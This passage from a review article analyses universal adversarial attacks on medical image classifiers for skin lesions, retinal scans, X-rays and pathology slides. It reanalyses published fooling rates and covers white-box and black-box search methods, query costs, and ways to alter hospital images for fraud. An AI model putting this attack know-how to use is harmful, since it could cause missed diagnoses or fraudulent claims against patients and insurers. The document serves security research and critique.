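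| Skin lesions | 92.2% (14.1%) | 90.0% (11.8%) | 97–99% |
| Retinal OCT | 70.2% (1.0%) | 73.9% (3.4%) | 75% |
| Chest X-ray | 81.7% (2.4%) | 79.8% (3.0%) | 50% |

Hirano and his co-authors say in their abstract that non-targeted and targeted attacks both succeed more than 80% of the time. In their results for non-targeted attacks on Inception V3, the rate exceeds 80% only for skin lesions and, narrowly, for X-rays under the L2 limit. The X-ray rate under the L-infinity limit is just below 80%, and both OCT rates are well below. Across all seven networks, 15 of the 42 non-targeted rates exceed 80%, and 14 of those are for skin lesions.

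The OCT rates are nevertheless the clearest case of a model failing completely. Most of the perturbed scans were labeled CNV, and the fooling rates of 70.2% and 73.9% were close to the 75% ceiling. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the fooling rate, so the model still classified at least 25.3% of the scans correctly under the L2 pattern. That minimum is close to the 25% that a model would get by labeling every scan CNV.

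On chest X-rays, by contrast, the fooling rate of 81.7% was far above the ceiling, and no dominant class appeared. With the pattern added, Inception V3 labelled most normal images as pneumonia and most pneumonia images as normal. It had originally labelled 527 of the 540 test images correctly, and the pattern changed 441 labels. These counts imply that the attacked model was right on between 86 and 112 images, or 16% to 21%. Reversing its answers would therefore have made about four in five correct. The OCT classifier had a lower fooling rate, but its answers could not be corrected this way.

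Part of the 92.2% success rate on skin lesions reflects the classifier's general sensitivity to noise rather than the universal pattern. Random noise alone changed the labels of 14.1% of the photographs, about 425, compared with 34 OCT scans and 13 X-rays. Class imbalance also helps the attacker, as it probably did with COVID-Net. Most perturbed lesions were classified as actinic keratosis or dermatofibroma, both rare in the data. Hirano and colleagues suggest that training on unbalanced data may be a cause of the vulnerability, but it can't be the only one, because the OCT and X-ray rates were also high and those datasets were perfectly balanced.

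Chance in the choice of test images adds little uncertainty to the success rates. Given the number of images in the study, the 95% margin of error is about 1 percentage point for skin lesions, 1.5 for OCT and 3 for X-rays. It is less clear how much the rates would change if someone retrained the same network or recomputed the perturbation with the images in a different order, because the published rates are single values with no spread over repeated runs.

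### Targeted attacks

For the targeted attacks, Hirano and colleagues chose two labels per task, one that would be serious for the patient and one harmless. They used patterns of half the earlier size, 2%, on skin lesions and X-rays, and kept 6% for OCT. Their results under the L2 limit appear below. The random control is almost equal to the baseline, and the last column is a rough correction for it:

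$$\frac{R_s - R_0}{1 - R_0}$$

where $R_s$ is the targeted success rate and $R_0$ the rate for the random control. It estimates the share of the other images that the pattern won over, on the assumption that images which already had the label kept it.

| Task | Target label | Targeted success rate | Random control | Share of other images won over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Ordinary mole | 93.3% | 65.6% | 81% |
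| Skin lesions | Melanoma | 94.4% | 12.2% | 94% |
| Retinal OCT | Normal | 84.1% | 25.7% | 79% |
| Retinal OCT | CNV | 95.9% | 24.8% | 95% |
| Chest X-ray | Normal | 96.1% | 52.8% | 92% |
| Chest X-ray | Pneumonia | 93.3% | 47.2% | 87% |

Here, the claim of "over 80%" success holds for every Inception V3 row, though the correction puts the figure for normal retina just below 80%. The claim holds less well under the L-infinity limit, where the success rate for melanoma was about 75%.

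The two skin-lesion attacks look equally successful before the correction, but afterwards melanoma is clearly the easier target. Only a ninth of the test photographs show melanoma, so this fits the idea that models tend to assign perturbed images to rare classes. Rarity does not explain the OCT results, however, because all four retinal classes are equally common and it was still easier to make the model classify scans as CNV than as healthy. The non-targeted perturbation also made it classify most scans as CNV, so this network seems generally biased towards that label when its input is disturbed.

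The targeted and non-targeted results for OCT are more similar than they look. The targeted pattern raised the share of scans labelled CNV from about 25% to 95.9%, so it must have changed the labels of about 71% of the scans. The non-targeted pattern of the same size changed just as many, with the algorithm free to choose any label. Fixing the target label in advance therefore did not reduce the number of labels changed in this case.

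### The COVID-19 models

The 2020 study of COVID-Net used a smaller test set and weaker patterns. Its two versions, called Small and Large, classified 92.6% and 94.4% of the clean test X-rays correctly. The average image had an L-infinity norm of 237, so patterns of 1% and 2% changed a pixel by at most 2.4 and 4.7 grey levels. Hirano and colleagues reported these fooling rates on the test images, again with random controls in brackets:

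| Pattern | COVID-Net Small | COVID-Net Large |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 1% | 58.0% (0.4%) | 81.0% (3.9%) |
| L-infinity, 1% | 64.9% (1.3%) | 77.1% (3.5%) |
| L2, 2% | 87.4% (16.0%) | 85.7% (22.1%) |
| L-infinity, 2% | 87.4% (13.4%) | 85.7% (19.9%) |

Perturbations of 1% fooled the larger model more often than the smaller one, by 12 to 23 percentage points. At 2% the difference disappeared, because both models labeled almost every normal and pneumonia image as COVID-19 and neither rate could go much higher. Comparing two models at a single perturbation size can therefore miss a difference that a smaller perturbation would reveal. Targeted perturbations of 2% succeeded 93.9% to 100% of the time across all three target labels.

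The researchers define the fooling rate in this study as the share of images with a wrong label, whereas in 2021 they counted changed labels. The figures fit the 2021 definition better. COVID-Net Small mislabelled 17 of the 231 clean test images, yet its fooling rate for a weak random pattern is 0.4%, which is one image, and noise could hardly have corrected the other 16. The 2% results also fit a count of changed labels better. With every image labelled COVID-19, both models would be wrong on exactly 200 images, but the reported rates correspond to 202 images for one model and 198 for the other. Those would be the numbers of changed labels if the two models had already labelled 29 and 33 clean images COVID-19. In the targeted experiments with Small, weak random patterns did leave 28 or 29 images with that label.

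Hirano and colleagues thought COVID-Net was more vulnerable than networks for everyday photographs, which in earlier work needed perturbations of at least 5% before attacks succeeded 80% of the time. They suggested that chest X-rays are so similar that many lie close to a decision boundary. Random noise of 2% changed up to 22.1% of COVID-Net's labels, which gives this explanation some support, but random noise of 4% changed at most 7.4% of the labels from the X-ray classifiers in the 2021 study. Both groups of models classified X-rays, but their training data and classes differed, so the weakness probably comes more from COVID-Net and its 152 training images of COVID-19 than from X-rays in general.

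The small test set also limits what one can conclude. The margin of error on 87.4% of 231 images is about four percentage points, and with only 31 COVID-19 images, a single image changes that class's rate by more than three points.

### What the errors mean for patients

A false positive, which is a finding of disease in a healthy patient, can lead to anxiety and unneeded tests. In an epidemic it also inflates the case count, as Hirano and colleagues noted about COVID-Net. A false negative is a missed disease, so treatment starts late or not at all. For melanoma or pneumonia, this is usually the worse error.

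The fooling rate doesn't distinguish missed disease from other misdiagnoses. If one pattern makes a model label all 3,360 OCT test scans normal and another makes it label them all CNV, both have a fooling rate of 75%. The first makes the model miss the disease in 2,520 scans. With the second, the model misses no disease, but it diagnoses disease in 840 healthy eyes and the wrong disease in 1,680 others, some of which would need a different treatment.

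The fooling rate also depends on how common the disease is, and test sets with equal numbers of images in each class don't reflect most clinics. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, a perturbation that made an accurate model label every image "normal" would have a fooling rate of only 5%, even though the model would miss every case.

A targeted attack lets the attacker choose whether to cause missed diagnoses or false alarms. In the 2021 experiment on X-rays, the model labeled 96.1% of the images "normal" when one pattern was added. It labeled the other 21 images "pneumonia", so it must have missed at least 249 of the 270 patients who had the disease. The pattern for "pneumonia" caused at least 234 false alarms among 270 healthy people. The corresponding attack on skin lesions led the model to report melanoma in about 2,846 photographs, although only 335 showed it.

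If an attacker made all of a hospital's X-rays come back positive for COVID-19, staff would presumably suspect the software within a day. A run of normal results would be less conspicuous, as would an attack on a few chosen patients. Hirano and colleagues mention insurance fraud and the manipulation of drug and device approvals as possible motives for targeted attacks. An attacker with such a motive would not need to perturb many images.

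### Later results on the same and other images

The same research group returned to the three tasks twice. *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification* (2021) describes an attack that doesn't need the model's gradients. In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) reused the trained networks but computed the perturbations from everyday photographs. Against Inception V3, these perturbations reached fooling rates of about 80% on skin lesions and 50% on X-rays, where the model labelled nearly every image normal.

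For comparison, Minagi and colleagues reused the earlier patterns computed from medical images, and they report melanoma and benign keratosis as the dominant skin classes for Inception V3. In the 2021 paper, the dominant classes under the L2 limit, which Minagi and colleagues also used for skin lesions, are actinic keratosis and dermatofibroma. Minagi and colleagues do not explain the difference. The finding that most images end up in a few classes is well supported, but it seems less certain which classes these are.

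These studies share authors, images and code, so they are weak as replications. An independent result comes from the University of Warwick, where Foote, Asif and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-18, a small version of ResNet pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise tumour cells in microscope images of breast tissue (*Now You See It, Now You Don't*). They had 1,157 patches with at least five tumour cells and 878 with none, and the network classified 89% of unseen patches correctly. They then computed one pattern by raising the summed loss over the training patches that contained tumour. When they added it to 376 test patches in which the network had correctly found a tumour, the network missed the tumour in 319 (84.8%).

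All of these errors are false negatives. Since there are only two classes and the pattern came from tumour images alone, the attack in effect targeted "no tumour". Foote and colleagues did not add the pattern to images of healthy tissue, so we cannot tell whether it made the model swap the two classes, as on the chest X-rays, or always answer "no tumour". They also reported neither a random control nor the size of the universal pattern, so the 84.8% is hard to compare with other rates. Their image-specific attacks were stronger, succeeding 100% of the time even when no pixel changed by more than the smallest amount an image file can record.

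Foote and colleagues did test whether the perturbations would mislead a specialist. In two rounds, a pathologist labelled 20 tumour patches and their perturbed copies without knowing which were which. The pathologist recognised 17 of the originals and 18 of the copies as tumour in one round, and 18 of each in the other. The test involved only one person, and it is unclear from the paper whether the perturbations were universal or image-specific. Still, it is better evidence than side-by-side pictures that such changes leave a human diagnosis intact.

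The most recent result also concerns tissue under the microscope. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations*, expanded a preprint of the previous year. Their main target was UNI2-h, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of pathology slides. Such a model turns an image into a list of features, and a simple classifier then reads the tissue type from the features. Instead of raising the loss for a diagnosis, the attackers looked for a pattern $v$ that makes the features of the perturbed image as unlike those of the clean image as possible. If $f(x)$ is the list of features for image $x$, they minimised the average over the sample of the cosine similarity

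$$\frac{f(x)\cdot f(x+v)}{\|f(x)\|_2\,\|f(x+v)\|_2}$$

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The attacker does not need to know the diagnoses, nor even which diagnoses the model will later have to make.

On images of bowel tissue in nine classes, the pattern reduced the accuracy of UNI2-h from 97.37% to 12.27%. That is close to the 11% a model would score by always giving the same answer if all nine classes were equally common. The test images came from 50 patients who had not contributed to the sample. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect. The pattern was somewhat less effective on smooth muscle than on other tissue, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the muscle's uniform texture.

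Wang and colleagues also compared the universal pattern with more specific ones. Image-specific patterns for the same model reduced accuracy to zero on the images they were computed for, but left it at 95.00% when added to other images. Patterns computed for a single tissue class reduced accuracy on that class to 1.42% for the images used to compute them and 29.80% for new images. The universal pattern reduced accuracy to similar levels on both, 14.10% and 12.27% respectively. It also worked, though less consistently, on slide collections that weren't used to compute it. In one collection, which contained tumours from 6 organs, accuracy fell by between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points depending on the model.

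The fall of 85.1 points to 12.27% means that at least 85.1% of the labels changed. That is within the range of the 2021 fooling rates, so it doesn't show that attacks have become far stronger since then. The pattern could also change a pixel by up to 20 grey levels, about twice the limit for skin photographs and X-rays. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) object that research on medical images relies largely on success rates, which don't measure the strength of a perturbation or how the altered image looks. The objection applies here because a rate of 85% at 20 grey levels may well be a weaker result than 80% at 10. The models and images also differ, which prevents a direct comparison.

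Still, the choice of algorithm matters. When Wang and colleagues attacked UNI2-h with a pattern from the fast gradient sign method, accuracy fell to 67.2%, while their own method reduced it to 12.3%. Hirano and colleagues used the same older method for each step, although they repeated it over many images. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* also reports higher fooling rates on everyday photographs for newer algorithms than for the one the medical studies built on. None of the later medical studies described here reran the three 2021 tasks with a stronger algorithm, so the 2021 rates are best treated as minimums for those networks at those perturbation sizes. A better algorithm could gain little on OCT scans while one class dominates, but on chest X-rays it could swap more of the labels or reach the same 80% with a fainter pattern.

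## What data, access and computing does the attack need?

In their 2021 study, Hirano and colleagues had the weights of every model they attacked, the images they had trained it on, and full control of its input files. An attacker outside the laboratory may have none of these. Any attack with a universal perturbation also takes separate work to compute the perturbation once, add it to each new image, and get the altered image to the model in place of the original.

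### Computing once, adding many times

Adding the perturbation to an image takes almost no computing. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels consists of 268,203 numbers, so it takes 268,203 additions. Inception V3 performs about 5 billion multiply-and-add operations to classify the same image, nearly 20,000 times as many. A very simple program can add the perturbation without access to the model.

Creating the pattern takes more computing, but how much more is hard to determine because neither the article by Hirano and colleagues nor the two later studies from the same group give a running time. Hirano and colleagues conclude that attackers can cause failed diagnoses "at lower costs" because one perturbation can be reused for every image.

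The published settings give a rough count of at most 105,000 gradients for the attack, since the program went through the 7,000 skin photographs at most 15 times. Fine-tuning the classifier took 50 passes through the same photographs, or at least 350,000 gradients, so anyone with enough computing power to fine-tune such a model also has enough to attack it. If a graphics card computed 100 gradients a second, which is a modest assumption, the gradients for the attack would take about 18 minutes.

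The same count weakens the argument that a universal perturbation saves computing because it can be reused. The simplest image-specific attack needs one gradient per image, so 105,000 gradients would also produce 105,000 individual patterns, or 5,250 stronger ones at 20 steps per image. These figures are upper limits, since the program skips images it has already fooled, but they suggest that a universal perturbation saves computing only for an attacker who wants to alter thousands of images. The more important advantage is in access, because once the pattern exists, the attacker can apply it anywhere, even on a machine that could not run the model.

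### Searching with confidence scores alone

An attacker can't read a classifier's weights if the company that owns it sells it as a closed product or runs it on its own servers. Koga and Takemoto (2022), in *Simple Black-Box Universal Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, searched for universal perturbations using only confidence scores, the probabilities that the model outputs for each label. They adapted the search from SimBA, an earlier method that finds a perturbation for one image at a time.

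The search starts from a pattern of zeros. At each step, the program picks a wave pattern at random from a fixed set and adds a small amount of it to the current pattern $v$, shrinking the result if it exceeds the size limit. It then adds this candidate $v'$ to every image in a sample and sums the model's confidence in the labels that the clean images received. The candidate replaces $v$ if the sum has fallen:

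$$\sum_{x} p\big(C(x) \mid x+v'\big) < \sum_{x} p\big(C(x) \mid x+v\big)$$

If the sum has not fallen, the program tries subtracting the wave instead, and if that fails too, it leaves $v$ unchanged. In a targeted attack, it keeps a candidate that raises the total confidence in the target label. The search ends after 5,000 steps, or sooner if every image in the sample has changed its label (or, in a targeted attack, has the target label).

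The waves come from the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses to represent images as sums of coarse and fine waves. Koga and Takemoto used only the coarser waves, roughly the lowest tenth of the frequencies, because changing single pixels at random may be a less effective way to search a large image. Their results suggest that a universal perturbation does not have to consist of fine detail, although Zhang and colleagues attributed much of the effect of such perturbations to fine detail.

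Koga and Takemoto assumed that an attacker has no access to the training data, so they computed the patterns from part of the test set and measured success on the rest. They attacked the same trained networks as in 2021. The table gives the fooling rates for Inception V3, with random controls in brackets, alongside the rates the group had obtained with gradients. The patterns were the same relative size as in 2021 for skin lesions and X-rays (4%), but larger for OCT scans (8% instead of 6%).

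| Task | Images used | L2 limit | L-infinity limit | With gradients, L2 | With gradients, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 1,000 | 78.8% (13.6%) | 65.6% (10.2%) | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| Retinal OCT | 800 | 31.7% (1.6%) | 44.9% (3.3%) | 70.2% | 73.9% |
| Chest X-ray | 200 | 41.8% (2.1%) | 44.1% (2.6%) | 81.7% | 79.8% |

Koga and Takemoto say that their patterns compare favourably with earlier ones, which took seven to ten times as many images to compute. They cite the skin-lesion rate under the L2 limit, where their search does best. On OCT scans and X-rays, it reached about half of the earlier rates, or 61% at best. They also summarise their non-targeted rates as 40% to 80%, excluding cases close to the random control. The OCT rate of 31.7% is below that range, although it is about twenty times its control.

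The X-ray fooling rates understate how many healthy patients would be misdiagnosed. According to the preprint *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, the model labelled most perturbed X-rays pneumonia. Labelling every X-ray pneumonia would give a fooling rate of 50%, so a rate of 41.8% means that about four in five healthy patients would be diagnosed with pneumonia. The gradient-based attack had found a pattern that swapped the two labels, but the random search did not.

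For skin lesions, Koga and Takemoto also repeated the search with different random seeds, and the fooling rate hardly changed. The 2021 study did not include this check.

### How many images?

The number of images matters to an attacker because medical images are private and hard to collect. Koga and Takemoto repeated the skin-lesion attack with smaller samples. With 100 photographs, the pattern changed more than 50% of the labels that Inception V3 gave to new photographs. With 500 it changed more than 60%, and with 1,000 about 79%. The fooling rate was higher on the sampled photographs than on new ones, but the gap narrowed as the sample grew.

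A hundred photographs drawn at random from this collection would include about 67 ordinary moles, 11 melanomas and one dermatofibroma. The attacker therefore doesn't need a balanced sample, or even one that includes every diagnosis. But the sample came from the same archive as the model's training photographs. An attacker with pictures from another clinic and camera might do worse, and the experiment does not test this.

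### Targeted attacks that failed

The search could push images towards a disease label much more easily than towards a harmless one. The figures below are for Inception V3, under the L2 limit for skin lesions and X-rays and the L-infinity limit for OCT. The last column corrects for images that already had the target label, in the same way as for the 2021 results.

| Target label | Targeted success rate | Random control | Share of other images won over |
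|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mole | 63.8% | 64.8% | none |
| Melanoma | 60.9% | 10.4% | 56% |
| Normal retina | 27.3% | 27.2% | under 1% |
| CNV | 92.2% | 25.2% | 90% |
| Normal chest X-ray | 67.1% | 54.4% | 28% |
| Pneumonia | 91.8% | 45.9% | 85% |

The attack aimed at ordinary moles had no effect, even though its uncorrected rate is higher than the melanoma attack's. Against Inception V3, this attacker could cause many false alarms but could hardly hide disease, though results differ for other architectures. Since missing a disease is usually the worse error, the fooling rates understate the difference between black-box and white-box attacks.

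Koga and Takemoto offer two reasons for the failures. The random search has less information than a gradient provides, and ordinary moles are so common that the success rate starts high and has little room to rise. The second reason can't explain the OCT and X-ray failures, because those samples contained equal numbers of images from each class. In 2021, Hirano and his co-authors used gradients to find smaller patterns that lead to the harmless labels in all three tasks, so such patterns exist, and the random search probably failed to find them.

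### Ten million evaluations

Without gradients, the attacker has to run the model many more times. In the skin-lesion attack, the search takes up to 5,000 steps, tries up to two candidates at each step and tests each candidate on 1,000 photographs:

$$5{,}000 \times 2 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000{,}000$$

Koga and Takemoto multiply the number of steps by the number of images to get an upper limit of 5 million evaluations, but this counts only one candidate per step. By the same calculation as above, the limit is 8 million for OCT and 2 million for X-rays. They also tried different step sizes and frequency ranges and kept the best, and none of these totals include the evaluations used for that.

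How long ten million evaluations take depends on how the attacker reaches the model. On the attacker's own copy of the software, at an assumed 500 images a second, the search would take less than six hours. Through an online service that answered one query a second, it would take about 116 days. A classifier in a clinic that reads 500 images a day would need 55 years, so an attacker couldn't hide the search among the clinic's ordinary cases. A smaller sample reduces the maximum number of evaluations in proportion. With 100 photographs, the limit is a million, and the fooling rate still exceeds 50%.

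Koga and Takemoto argue that the number of queries matters little for a universal perturbation, because the attacker makes them once and can then use the pattern on any number of images. They compare their search with SimBA, which may take up to 5,000 steps for each image. By this comparison, the universal search takes fewer queries once the attacker wants to fool more images than the sample contains.

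However, this comparison uses the maximum number of queries for each attack. A search for one image can stop as soon as that image's label changes, while the universal search stops early only if the labels of the whole sample change. On X-rays, the non-targeted patterns left more than half of the labels unchanged, so the universal search would almost certainly have run to the end. The image-specific attack can therefore probably be used on more images than the limits imply before it needs more queries than the universal attack. The comparison also leaves out the risk of discovery. A service that keeps records would hold millions of near-copies of the same thousand photographs, all sent before the attack began.

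The search also depends on the confidence scores, because a diagnostic label alone doesn't show whether a small change has helped. Koga and Takemoto acknowledge this and mention image-specific attacks that need only the label, but they did not try to build a universal one. They argue that scores are likely to be available because doctors need them to decide how far to trust a result.

### Photographs instead of medical images

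Hospitals guard patient images, so an attacker may lack suitable ones. Minagi and colleagues tested whether this would prevent an attack by computing patterns from 100,000 photographs in ImageNet, the collection used for pretraining. They used the same algorithm as in the 2021 study, but ran it through the images only once. For the OCT and X-ray models, they first converted the photographs to greyscale.

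The photographs have no diagnosis, but the model still gives each of them one of its labels. The algorithm looks for a step that changes this meaningless label. The attacker then adds the finished pattern to real medical images.

Against Inception V3, these patterns were weaker than patterns of the same size made from medical images, but far stronger than random ones. Their fooling rates were about 80% on skin lesions, 50% on X-rays, and 60% on OCT scans at 8% relative size. Minagi and his co-authors repeated the experiment with Open Images, another public collection, which the networks had not seen in pretraining. Fooling rates were similar on skin lesions and X-rays but lower on OCT, at about 40%.

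The targeted attacks were more successful. For five of the six target labels, patterns made from ImageNet photographs caused the models to give more than 97% of medical images the chosen label, about as many as patterns of the same size made from medical images. These five labels include the ordinary mole, the normal retina and the normal X-ray, so an attacker with access to gradients but no medical images could hide disease. The black-box search mostly failed to do this. For the sixth label, pneumonia, the rate was 60.0%, compared with 45.0% for the random control.

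Minagi and colleagues attribute the exception to the X-ray models labeling about 80% of the everyday photographs as pneumonia. The algorithm skips images that already have the target label, so it had few left to learn from. The same imbalance explains why the non-targeted pattern made the models label nearly every X-ray "normal", since most of the photographs could only change from pneumonia to normal. Minagi and colleagues give the same explanation for the weaker attacks that targeted the "normal" label on retinal scans, but it doesn't fit Inception V3, which gave that label to 98.2% of the perturbed scans.

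Minagi and colleagues suggest that patterns computed from everyday photographs work on medical images because the medical networks were pretrained on such photographs. They cite earlier work which found that a network remains similar to its pretrained version after fine-tuning. Many of its filters then respond to a faint pattern in much the same way whether it is added to an image of a dog or a lung, and only the final labels differ. In support of this explanation, the photograph-based patterns were less effective on two of the three tasks against networks trained without pretraining.

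Pretraining is probably not the whole explanation. Zhang and colleagues found that, in attacks on networks that classify everyday photographs, the images used to compute a targeted pattern hardly matter. That would make it easier to substitute one kind of image for another in any network, although pretraining may well strengthen the effect.

The table compares the three approaches for Inception V3, with patterns of 4% relative size under the L2 limit. The computing column gives the upper limit for skin lesions.

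| Study | Images | Access | Computing | Skin-lesion fooling rate | X-ray fooling rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hirano and colleagues | 7,000 skin photographs, 1,800 X-rays | Weights | 105,000 gradients | 92.2% | 81.7% |
| Minagi and colleagues | 100,000 everyday photographs | Weights | 100,000 gradients | about 80% | about 50% |
| Koga and Takemoto | 1,000 skin photographs, 200 X-rays | Confidence scores | 10 million evaluations | 78.8% | 41.8% |

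Each of the later studies removes only one requirement. Minagi and colleagues needed no medical images but still needed the model's gradients, and they say their attack is not a complete black-box attack. Koga and Takemoto did without gradients but used medical images. The attacker most people would worry about has neither gradients nor medical images, and would have to run the black-box search on everyday photographs. Minagi and colleagues think this may be possible, but neither study tried it.

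They also argue that gradients are easier to obtain than expected. Developers often publish medical models so that others can improve them, as with COVID-Net, and hospitals that can't share patient data may share trained models instead. For a closed model, they suggest that an attacker could estimate the weights, because many medical classifiers start from the same few public networks. The argument about shared models is sound for research models, whose weights anyone can download. Whether estimating a closed model's weights is enough depends on whether a perturbation computed for the stand-in model also works on the real one.

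### Between the scanner and the model

In all three studies, the researchers added the pattern to an image on their own computer and gave the result to the classifier. In a hospital, an image passes through several systems before it reaches a classifier. A scanner usually saves it in a standard file format called DICOM and sends it to the hospital's picture archive (PACS), from which workstations and diagnostic software retrieve it. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026), a report from a meeting of the US Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), identifies risks at nearly every stage, from ordering the scan to writing the report. It also lists stolen passwords, and USB drives and discs that can carry malicious software into a hospital.

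Where the attacker alters the image also affects whether the pattern works. Hirano and colleagues resized every image to 299 by 299 pixels and computed a pattern of that size. A hospital X-ray is usually two or three thousand pixels across, so an attacker who changes it in the archive needs a pattern that still works after the diagnostic software shrinks the image and perhaps crops it or adjusts its contrast. The attacker could instead break into the diagnostic software and add the pattern after these steps, but someone with that much control could simply change the diagnosis. None of the three studies tested whether a pattern still works after such processing.

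Attackers still face easier conditions with medical images than in some other settings. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (Finlayson, Chung and colleagues, 2018) notes that hospitals take images in standard positions and with standard exposure. An attacker can therefore expect X-rays to look much alike, whereas someone who wants to mislead a self-driving car has to allow for changing light and angles.

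Finlayson and colleagues point out that people who submit images to a model can influence its output without access to the model or the computers that host it. For example, if an insurer runs a classifier on scans from clinics, each clinic controls its files until it sends them.

### Who would want to do it?

Finlayson and colleagues describe mostly financial motives. The United States spent about 3.3 trillion dollars on health care in 2016, and they cite an estimate that medical fraud amounted to as much as 272 billion dollars in 2011. Some clinics already practise "upcoding", recording the diagnosis or procedure that brings the highest payment, and insurers respond by demanding test results as proof. Finlayson and colleagues expect that insurers will eventually require an algorithm to confirm some diagnoses. A clinic could then earn money by altering the image so that the algorithm confirms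 the diagnosis, and an insurer could avoid paying by altering it so that the algorithm does not.

Drug trials offer a second motive, because regulators increasingly accept medical images as evidence that a drug works. Finlayson and colleagues cite median revenue of 1.67 billion dollars for a cancer drug within four years of approval, so a company would gain a great deal if software slightly overstated tumour shrinkage. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019), whose team included legal experts, made the argument about fraud in *Science*, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning*. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of such attacks in eye care, discusses one of their scenarios. Public guidelines often oblige insurers to pay for a procedure when the patient meets certain criteria, so the reading of an eye scan could determine who pays.

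Submitting a genuine scan from another patient who has the disease would be a simpler fraud, but an insurer could detect the swap by comparing the new image with the patient's earlier ones. According to the 2018 paper, retinas, X-rays and skin photographs are often as distinctive as fingerprints. A faint perturbation leaves the patient's own features in place. Specialists also often disagree about borderline images, according to the paper, so a reviewer would find it hard to prove that the software had been misled in such a case.

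These are good reasons to expect adversarial attacks in general, but weaker reasons to expect universal ones. A clinic that wants to inflate its claims has the images and the time to work on each, so image-specific perturbations would suit it at least as well and would not leave the same pattern in every file. A universal perturbation is more useful to an attacker who can't compute a new one for each image. Malicious software in an archive could add a stored pattern to scans as they pass through, and a dishonest clinic without technical staff could buy the pattern from someone else.

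### Has it happened?

The literature described here documents no case of an adversarial perturbation in a real hospital or insurance claim. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2019) wrote in its notice of the *Science* article that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack* likewise reported that, according to the researchers, nobody had identified such an attack in health care.

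More recent statements concern cyberattacks of every kind. Po-Hao Chen, who chairs SIIM's security committee, told the society's 2026 meeting that no published data exist on successful attacks against radiology departments specifically. Healthcare in Europe also quotes him as saying that such attacks have increased exponentially since 2000, which is hard to assess without data. Health Imaging's *Imaging AI adds value to patient data* describes how someone could hide malicious content in the opening section of a DICOM file and push it into an otherwise secure archive, but reports no publicly disclosed attack of this type.

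The lack of cases is only moderate evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful attack would look like an ordinary misdiagnosis and few people would think to check the pixels. On the other hand, criminals often break into hospitals and have found easier ways to make money there. Healthcare in Europe cites FBI figures of 460 ransomware attacks and 182 data breaches at US health organisations in 2025. In a ransomware attack, intruders lock the hospital's data and demand payment. Intruders who can encrypt an image archive could probably also alter the images in it, so access is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. But a ransomware gang has no reason to prefer subtle changes to a diagnosis over an immediate payment.

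### Guidance and rules

Security guidance for hospitals deals mainly with access to the images. In 2025, SIIM and the American College of Radiology (ACR) endorsed a white paper that replaces their 2019 guidelines. According to AuntMinnie's *White paper endorsed by ACR, SIIM stresses cybersecurity*, it calls on imaging departments to control access, secure their devices and protect patients' identities, and explains how to restore normal operations after an attack. At the 2026 meeting, one of its authors warned staff never to load the contents of a portable drive or disc into hospital systems without checking them carefully. Such measures make it harder to insert any altered image.

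Older equipment makes the advice hard to follow. Hardner (2026) cites the white paper's figure of seven to ten years for the average life of an imaging device, and quotes an expert who has seen machines twice that age. Many older machines predate current security standards. Finlayson and colleagues made a similar point about hospital software in 2018. Most US hospitals were still using a 1978 edition of the international disease codes in 2013, so a diagnostic model with a known weakness might also stay in use for years.

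According to The ICE Community, the ACR's council approved a first set of practice guidelines for imaging AI in 2026, and the ACR's data science institute has described a registry that clinics can use to monitor how well their AI software performs. Such monitoring could reveal a universal perturbation that makes a model give most patients the same diagnosis, but it would be much less likely to reveal a few altered claims.

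Rules for manufacturers could require devices to resist the perturbation itself, as the *Science* article proposed in 2019. According to *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), a summary by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, the article suggested that regulators assess how well a device withstands adversarial attacks before approving it.

Much like this proposal, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems, a category that includes many medical devices, to have measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate". This duty does not yet apply to medical devices. In the United States, manufacturers of connected devices must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) how they will find and fix security weaknesses. Draft FDA guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices also lists inputs crafted to deceive a model among the threats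 manufacturers should consider. Neither the Act nor the draft guidance sets a maximum fooling rate or specifies whether manufacturers must test universal perturbations as well as image-specific ones.

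## Are some convolutional architectures less vulnerable than others?

In the body of their 2021 paper, Hirano and colleagues qualified their claim that vulnerability depends very little on architecture. They found that fooling rates partly depended on it, and called VGG16 and VGG19 relatively robust. The table gives the fooling rates of all seven networks for non-targeted attacks, with the rates for random controls in brackets. The perturbations had a relative size of 4% on skin lesions and X-rays and 6% on OCT scans.

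| Network | Skin, L2 | OCT, L2 | X-ray, L2 | Skin, L-infinity | OCT, L-infinity | X-ray, L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 92.2% (14.1%) | 70.2% (1.0%) | 81.7% (2.4%) | 90.0% (11.8%) | 73.9% (3.4%) | 79.8% (3.0%) |
| VGG16 | 87.6% (4.9%) | 72.4% (0.2%) | 49.8% (2.2%) | 86.4% (3.5%) | 74.9% (1.8%) | 50.0% (2.2%) |
| VGG19 | 89.2% (5.2%) | 72.8% (0.4%) | 49.3% (3.9%) | 87.0% (3.7%) | 74.7% (2.1%) | 49.3% (4.4%) |
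| ResNet50 | 91.9% (11.6%) | 71.2% (1.1%) | 72.6% (7.2%) | 87.9% (10.1%) | 74.8% (5.4%) | 73.0% (7.4%) |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 94.5% (16.7%) | 69.6% (1.4%) | 78.0% (2.6%) | 90.3% (15.2%) | 74.0% (3.2%) | 77.0% (3.3%) |
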